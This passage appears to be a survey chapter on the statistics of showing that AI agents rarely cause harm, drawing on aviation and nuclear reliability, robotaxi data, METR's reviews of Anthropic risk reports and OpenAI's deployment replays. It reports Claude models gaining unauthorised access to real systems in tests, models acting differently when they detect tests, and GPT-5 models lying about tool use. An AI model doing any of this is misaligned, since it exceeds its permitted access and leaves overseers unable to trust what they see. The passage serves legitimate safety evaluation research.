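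The remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run such that all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple construction. It assigns an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth look. These probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many looks, and each replaces δ in Okamoto's formula. After 10,000 runs the half-width is 0.034, compared with 0.0136 for a single planned look.

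That construction is wasteful because it treats every look as a separate experiment, although consecutive looks share nearly all their data. A better one uses an imaginary gambler for each candidate value q of the violation probability. The gambler starts with one coin and bets on the outcome of every run, at odds that would be fair if q were the true value. By Ville's inequality, a gambler at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty coins. So the tester can rule out q at 95% confidence as soon as the gambler betting against it has twenty coins, without planning the looks in advance. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence.

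A gambler who starts with one coin and always stakes everything on a clean run has 1/(1 − q)ⁿ coins after n clean runs, which reaches twenty exactly when the 3/n rule excludes q. The zero-failure rule is therefore safe to watch continuously. But the first violation bankrupts this gambler, so the team in the example was not justified in continuing after one. If it had instead put half a coin on there never being a violation and spread the other half evenly over all possible rates, it would have needed about 37,000 clean runs instead of 30,000, but could have continued after a violation. The extra runs seem worthwhile, since few teams will throw away a month of testing because of one bad run.

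*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such sequences for a fixed set of test questions, using earlier models' results to decide which question to ask next. Picking questions at random was sometimes better. One reason is that when a selection rule rarely picks certain questions, the gambler has to bet cautiously in case one of them gives a surprising result.

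### Unsound intervals in common tools

A statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever the true value is. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the leading statistical model checkers. Five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, compared with only two of the ten that automatically determine when to stop.

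Many of the unsound methods use the normal approximation taught in introductory statistics courses, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. If there are no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 0. An agent that commits a violation once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of committing none in 1,000 runs, so this 95% interval would contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. More elaborate versions avoid such absurd results but still guarantee the claimed confidence only on average over all possible rates. Safety testers mostly deal with violation rates near zero, where the approximation is poor.

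Other tools use a good interval incorrectly. UPPAAL SMC, for example, recalculated the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough, which is the same repeated-looks mistake. MultiVeStA, the tool used for the language-model simulation that took 8,917 seconds, did this with the textbook interval, a scheme known as Chow–Robbins.

To test whether this matters in practice, Budde and colleagues repeatedly estimated expected totals on 44 standard benchmark problems at a claimed confidence of 95%. The Chow–Robbins intervals contained the true value 93.7% of the time on average, but only 72.3% of the time on the worst problem. They also built a small example in which the mean came from a large reward that about one run in a thousand collects. With 500 runs, the textbook interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs never collected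 the reward. Estimates of expected loss have the same problem when the loss comes from a rare catastrophe.

A sound upper limit on a mean again requires a known maximum. For a total over a limited number of steps, the tester can often get this maximum by multiplying the largest amount a single step can add by the number of steps. The team has since changed its own tool, MODES, to use sound methods by default.

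### A band around the whole distribution

A yes-or-no count discards the size of each loss. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, from 1956, keeps it. For every threshold x, let F(x) be the true probability that a run's loss is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the observed fraction of such runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every x at once. This is the same half-width that Okamoto's bound gives for a single threshold chosen in advance, so the tester gets all the other thresholds for nothing. The result is a band that contains the entire true distribution.

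In 2025 Budde and colleagues used the band to extend statistical model checking from means to quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk. Any distribution inside the band is possible, so they calculated each measure at the band's two edges and reported the range. The ranges all hold at once with the band's confidence, so δ does not have to be divided among them. One example was a model with 17 billion states that counts the draws needed to collect a full set of coupons. From 1,000 runs, they found that the 30% quantile was between 10 and 11 draws, and that the mean of the lowest 30% of runs was between 7.28 and 9.21.

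Their CVaR averages the lowest outcomes, which suits rewards, where low is bad. For an agent's losses, high is bad, and the band is much less useful at that end. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, its half-width is 0.0136, so up to 1.36% of the probability, more than the entire worst 1%, could lie above every loss in the sample. The band therefore gives no upper limit on the 99% VaR or CVaR except the largest possible loss, if that is known. Any better limit needs more than 18,445 runs.

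For a single percentile, counting the losses at or above it works much better than the band. In 10,000 runs, the number of losses at or above the true 99th percentile averages at least 100, and it falls below 84 less than 5% of the time. The 84th-largest loss in the sample is therefore an upper limit on the 99% VaR with 95% confidence.

Counting can also help bound CVaR when the maximum loss is known. Suppose no run can lose more than $1 million and all 10,000 sampled runs lost nothing. The band still allows a mean loss of up to $13,600 and a 99% CVaR of up to $1 million. By the 3/n rule, the probability of any loss is at most 0.03%, so the mean loss is at most $300 and the 99% CVaR is at most $30,000. The band is useful for checking many thresholds in the middle of the distribution, but poorly suited to showing that large losses are rare.

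### Choices that nobody has fixed

Sampling a run requires a rule for every choice in it. A finished agent's policy makes the agent's choices, but a model of the system may leave open what an attacker, a customer or another program will do. The model is then an MDP, and its violation probability depends on the rule used for those open choices.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools resolve the choices a model leaves open by picking uniformly at random. This can be badly misleading. The four-state agent in the last section could ask for a risky check as often as it liked, and its highest probability of eventual harm was 1. If it tosses a coin each time to decide whether to ask, the probability is 1.3%. A tool that picked at random would report a precise and statistically correct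 1.3%, even though the worst policy always ends in harm.

D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies as well as runs, representing each policy as a 32-bit number. At each choice, the simulation hashes that number together with the current state and uses the result to select the action. A policy therefore always acts the same way in the same state, and the computer doesn't have to store a list of its actions. The tester draws many such numbers and estimates the outcome of each policy from separate runs.

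Testing many policies raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. With 1,000 policies at 95% confidence each, about 50 intervals could miss the true value. Dividing δ by 1,000 keeps the chance of any miss to at most 5%. Under Okamoto's bound, this requires less than three times as many runs per policy, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Sampling policies can prove that a dangerous one exists, but it can't rule one out, because no statistical correction accounts for policies that were never sampled. If a model has 20 yes-or-no decisions and only one of the roughly one million combinations is disastrous, 1,000 random policies will almost certainly miss it.

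Kueffner and colleagues instead sample the transitions and calculate the worst case over policies. They keep a confidence sequence for each action in each state, and use value iteration to find upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of reaching a target. They also direct new runs towards the actions that look most important. On benchmark models, their best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while an earlier sound method needed 50 times as many. The result covers every policy, but the tester must know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any of them can have, and nobody knows either for an agent acting freely on the internet.

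### Reusing runs across scenarios

Testers of self-driving cars also have too many cases to check, since a few kinds of road can form any number of routes. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) test a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately, then combine the results.

The method must carry over both the car's progress toward breaking the requirement and its speed and position from one piece to the next. If a rule allows at most one near-stop, a near-stop on the straight road must still count when the car enters the intersection. A small state machine keeps count, and the method calculates how each piece changes the probabilities of the machine's states. Cars leaving the straight road may also be faster than those in the separate intersection tests, so the method gives more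 weight to intersection runs that began at speeds and positions similar to those of cars leaving the straight road.

The experiment covered seven routes and four requirements in a driving simulator. With 15 minutes for each of the four pieces, run in parallel, the method generated on average 14.6 times as many runs as testing each route directly for 15 minutes. Its estimates differed from those of a larger experiment by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct testing. When the four pieces shared 15 minutes, the two methods were about equally accurate, with average differences of 0.038 and 0.039. The saving comes from running pieces in parallel and using the same runs for many routes, so someone with only one route to test gains little.

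In the larger experiment, most of the combined estimates were close to the direct ones, but one differed by 0.116. Errors of this size would be much larger than any serious safety limit, and the method gives no confidence intervals. It also assumes that the controller reacts only to the present situation, and that cars leave one piece in conditions that the tests of the next piece cover. If a tester split an office agent's work in the same way, into reading a request, looking up a customer and sending a reply, the condition carried from each step to the next would be the whole conversation so far.

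### Independent runs, a fixed agent and a reliable judge

Dantas and colleagues argue that developers should write safety requirements for language-model agents as probabilities, for example that the probability of an agent accessing data without authentication must be below 0.01. They suggest learning a Markov chain from recorded runs and checking PCTL formulas on it. Counting violations directly in the runs is simpler and avoids errors in the learned chain, but it also relies on assumptions.

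Statistical model checking can sample whole runs of an agent, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that standard sampling theory does not directly apply to language-model agents, because each step depends on earlier steps and the same instructions can produce different plans. This is a good reason not to treat steps as separate samples, but it does not rule out sampling whole runs, because the method measures variation between runs.

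The main danger is dependence between runs. If an agent keeps notes between tasks or shares an account with other copies, one bad run can cause others. Repeating requests creates a less obvious dependence. Suppose a tester draws 100 requests and runs each 100 times without a violation. If violations depend mainly on chance during the run, this is close to 10,000 independent runs, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.03%. If certain requests always lead to a violation and the rest never do, the tester has learned about only 100 requests, and the limit is 3%. Drawing a new request for every run avoids this problem.

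Failed single attempts are also weaker evidence of safety when an agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous abilities that split a task, such as acquiring computing resources, into steps and start the agent at each one. Suppose there are four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then with 97.5% confidence, its probability of completing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures rest on the assumption that success is never more likely in real use than in the test, whatever the agent has learned from earlier attempts.

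The agent must also stay the same throughout the test. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which applies confidence sequences to card-playing agents, explicitly assumes that a fixed agent plays independent hands against fixed opponents. A commercial agent rarely stays fixed for long, since its developer may replace the model, edit its instructions or connect a new tool. Strictly speaking, the count of test runs then starts again from zero. Confidence sequences do not help, because they allow the tester to stop at any time but not to change the agent during the test.

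Finally, a person or program has to judge whether each run contains a violation, and that judge can be wrong. Younes and Simmons adapted Wald's test to judges with known error rates, and the same idea corrects the 3/n rule. If the judge misses 20% of violations, n runs judged free of violations give a limit of 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will flag about 30 in a 30,000-run test of a perfect agent, but a person can read 30 transcripts in an afternoon. Missed violations are a more serious problem, because finding them would mean reading the thousands of transcripts that the judge didn't flag. The rate of misses is also hard to measure, because this agent's violations may be subtler than the examples people used to test the judge.

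Even when all of these assumptions hold, plain counting needs a few times 1/ε runs to check a limit of ε, so it is practical only when that many runs are feasible. Events too rare to check this way need other methods, such as extrapolating from the most dangerous requests in the sample.

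## How much failure-free testing a claim about rare catastrophe needs

Aircraft and nuclear reactor engineers had to make claims about such rare events decades before anyone tested a language model, because their systems depend on software and may fail only extremely rarely.

### Numerical targets

The best-known target for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, or one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is reasonable because a fleet flies so many hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet during that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

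Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour to a risk budget. American guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in total, and each of ten subsystems can fail catastrophically in ten ways. Each kind of failure is then allowed a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, one catastrophe is expected over the life of the type, so the budget is, if anything, a little lenient.

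A reactor's protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software in the main protection system was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recalls that the original requirement was 1 in 10,000. The experts agreed that the evidence supported 1 in 1,000 but not the original figure, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case found that this was enough.

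For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, some prominent thresholds specify the size of a harm but not its probability, so they define the violation but leave out ε. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful system before they build it, much as Arthur Compton considered the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Even with that calculation, someone would have to decide what probability is acceptable.

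Companies mostly state their own risk assessments in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates as "low" the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models whose behaviour conflicts with what their developers intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. But she also thinks the science is immature, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a few months.

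### What a clean record supports

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester can conclude from the best possible result, a test with no failures. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so the chance of running for t hours without failure is exp(−λt). To represent complete ignorance, they treated every value of λ as equally plausible before the test.

A test of t₀ clean hours makes high rates less plausible. By Bayes' theorem, each λ now gets a weight proportional to exp(−λt₀), the probability that a system with that rate would have passed. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over these weights gives

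∫ exp(−λt) × t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. For an even chance of running 10⁹ hours without a failure, the tester must first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours. A 99% chance of getting through the next year without a failure would require 99 failure-free years.

The assumption of ignorance is pessimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic. It treats a million failures an hour as no less plausible than one in a century. But ordinary confidence limits give a similar result. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, and changing the statistical method will not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

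Testing to the Sizewell target was feasible. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test with roughly the larger number of demands after the software was licensed.

Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

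They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

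Part of this argument is out of date. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each came with expensive hardware, but a million copies of an agent running in parallel would cut the average wait for a failure to about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show about software, although later writers often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and the money available.

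However, they warned that as tests get longer, doubts about whether the simulated environment is accurate, and whether the program that judges each run is correct, start to matter more than the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of both. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

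Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because of what Anthropic counted: the larger pool included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Neither rate is an estimate of how often incidents happen in customer use, because neither pool is a sample of customer requests.

### Injuries and deaths on the road

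Self-driving cars are an easier case than aircraft, because human drivers kill people often enough to allow comparison. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

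Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, have since studied 56.7 million miles that the company's robotaxis drove without a human at the wheel. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the 95% interval for the reduction ran from 39% to 99%. This is good evidence of a large improvement for common injuries.

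The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so an equally deadly fleet would have a 25% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore fall short of what Kalra and Paddock asked for. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, so the right comparison for city streets is somewhat different.

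The injury figures provide some indirect evidence about fatal crashes, since many of these resemble serious crashes that somebody survived. But a fault that is rare and nearly always deadly would not show up in them. If a map error sent cars onto a railway line once in 200 million miles, the injury record might look excellent until the first collision with a train. The same problem affects any attempt to infer an agent's worst behaviour from its ordinary mistakes.

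### Starting with stronger beliefs

Nobody really starts from complete ignorance, so engineers can combine the test with what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini looked for initial beliefs that would make a thousand-hour test sufficient when the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours. In one of their examples, the tester has to believe before the test that the system has a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises that to 50%. Nearly all of the confidence therefore needs some justification other than the test.

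A good track record helps less than one might expect. Suppose a company's methods have produced n products, all of which met the standard. If we initially consider every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next product also meets the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones really did meet the standard. Anthropic claims in its report that experience with its earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones, but both assumptions are doubtful there, because new models are more capable than old ones and an earlier model with an undiscovered problem would look like a success.

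Aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence about how software was made. Rushby describes guidelines that list 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The corresponding failure rates are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, and he asks how the extra objective, one more kind of testing, could account for a hundredfold difference. Nobody has a good answer, yet the approach has not worked badly. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent airliners bore out their engineers' confidence. But equally competent engineers were wrong about Ariane 5, the European rocket that was lost on its first flight.

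A method called conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City University in London, asks for much less from the tester. Instead of a complete set of initial beliefs, the tester states only the ones that he or she can defend, and then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a system is perfect with respect to some harm, meaning that it will never cause it. If it is imperfect, its failure rate could be anything. Let u be the chance that an imperfect system passes the test. The chance that the system passes and then fails during a second period of the same length is 0.1u(1 − u), and the chance that it passes at all is 0.9 + 0.1u. Given a clean test, the probability of failure in the next period is therefore

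0.1u(1 − u)/(0.9 + 0.1u).

The worst value of u is about one half, because a system with that value is quite likely both to pass and to fail soon afterwards. The result is then 2.6%, compared with 50% under complete ignorance. Over longer periods the worst case rises towards 10% but never exceeds it, since a perfect system never fails.

This is a real improvement, but over very long periods the confidence comes almost entirely from the initial 90% belief in perfection, not from the test. That belief may be reasonable for a short shutdown program that somebody has proved correct. It is much harder to defend for a language model, which gives some probability to almost any text. A tester could replace perfection with a negligible failure rate, but would need a reason to believe in that rate before testing began.

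### Redundancy and simple backups

Another approach is to build a very reliable system from several less reliable ones. If three separately written programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 input in a billion. Engineers use this reasoning for physical components, which wear out at different times.

Multiplying the failure rates of redundant programs doesn't work for design faults. In experiments, separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, which makes programs fail together more often even if their programmers make mistakes independently. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of three programs fails only on a random 10% of those. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall.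 But all three fail together on 0.01 × 0.1³ of inputs, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times more often than the 1 in a billion that multiplying their failure rates gives. Language models that different companies trained on similar text probably have more in common than these programs, and copies of one model have more still.

Extra versions bring some improvement, but estimating how much requires measuring how often they fail together. If joint failures are as rare as the designers hope, measuring their rate again takes billions of hours of testing.

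Littlewood offers a better version of the idea, in which a simple backup guards a complex main system. At Sizewell B, the main protection system has 100,000 lines of software, and the backup is a much simpler set of hard-wired circuits. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to believe that it is probably perfect. If so, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most

P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

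If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, which nobody could have shown by testing the two together.

Multiplying the probabilities is easier to justify here than it was for the three programs. A hard input makes every program more likely to fail, but it can't change whether the backup contains a fault, which was settled when engineers designed it. The formula is also pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect backup as failing whenever the main system does.

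However, a reactor's emergency response is simply to shut down, and a few measurements are enough to trigger it. A simple backup for an office agent could cap payments or block file deletions. It could not recognise a ruinous sentence in an email, and a backup able to do that would be too complicated for anyone to believe it was perfect.

### Proof from a model of the world

The most ambitious alternative is to replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit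 on the probability of harm, and in principle that limit could be 10⁻⁹ without anyone running a billion tests.

Critics object mainly to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical and social world complete and accurate enough to support strong guarantees. The same gap between model and reality limits exact model checking, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed it out for ordinary software in 1993. Bridge builders allow for this gap by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, but software has no obvious equivalent.

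Anthropic's four incidents show how such a mismatch can arise. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Even a correct proof that an agent sealed inside the simulation would harm no outsiders would not have applied to these tests. Rushby observes that wrong requirements or assumptions seem to be the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems.

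A tester can quantify this objection with an approach that Littlewood and Strigini recommend for assumptions of any kind. The tester estimates the probability that the assumptions are false and supposes that the system fails whenever they are. If a proof limits the probability of harm to 10⁻⁹ but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the overall limit is about 1%. Proving a limit far below 1% therefore adds almost nothing until the world model becomes more trustworthy.

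Supporters can answer that an inexact world model is enough if it includes its own uncertainty and covers a wide range of possibilities, so that the proof holds in all of them. That seems promising for a narrow system with few outside connections, but less so for an agent with email and a web browser. The 1% in the example is a guess without evidence of how often proofs about software have turned out to be wrong in practice. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the tools for such proofs had improved but that nobody was collecting this evidence.

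### METR's review of a low-risk judgement

Anthropic's August 2026 report defends its rating with an eight-claim argument. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as carrying out harmful plans without anyone noticing. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the damage from various kinds of misalignment. The argument relies mostly on the strong prior evidence and backup systems discussed above, because no company could wait for a long enough failure-free record.

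METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

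A judgement based on models' limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

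When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knows only that a system has run for a few weeks without failure should give it an even chance of running for as long again without one. Weeks of use by very many people provide much better evidence about common failures, but only weak evidence about a catastrophe that might need an unusual opportunity.

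METR's main disagreement in that review was about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It thought the model might behave differently when it could tell it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Jurkovic and colleagues had a similar worry in October and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This may be their most serious criticism, because if a dangerous model would pass the tests almost as often as a safe one, by Bayes' theorem a pass should hardly change anyone's mind, however many tests there are.

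## Estimating how often a language model will misbehave after release

A developer can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it.

### Replaying real conversations

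OpenAI picks user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The fraction of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

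The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and the study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026 and replaced them in April, after making the simulation more realistic. They therefore completed the final forecasts after the release, but froze them before looking at data on the model's real behaviour.

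When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the test's six misses involved extremist content. Its prompts never produced such content from any of the models, so it predicted no change. The difference was much smaller in the other ten cases, where the simulation was right in 9 and the usual test in 7.

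Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and release. A forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting how rates change between releases, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

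The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. One large change was in lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies; the simulation had predicted 198. Developers need warning of such changes, but they don't know beforehand which rates will change, and therefore which forecasts to trust.

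The comparison with OpenAI's adversarial prompts on GPT-5.4 is less settled than the figures on direction suggest. The forecasts registered before release did better than the adversarial prompts on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The revised forecasts did better by a statistically significant margin, although it shrank after Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had made the adversarial prompts look worse.

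The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. The method can still discover such behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it by running an automated search over simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have caught the problem before release.

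To find the source of the errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Any difference from its real rates must come from the replay environment, such as a search tool that works differently. Replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations instead shows the effect of changes in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspected a difference between the system that generated the replayed replies and the one serving users, which OpenAI has since fixed. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, so very recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

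Replays were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On these and one related measure, the rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore have much less opportunity to do so in a replay.

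Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to replay, because a test must not change live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real session with an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitator access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services, and the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

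Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

These methods depend on counting, so they cannot measure very rare behaviour. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably detect only those with a rate of at least about 3 in 100,000, even if ten occurrences were always enough for detection. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

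### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A model that answers a query harmlessly once might still answer it harmfully one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful answers and still yield 1,000 elicitation probabilities, the largest of which help estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

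The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. For high scores, the fraction S of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

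ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest test scores, then extend the line to queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

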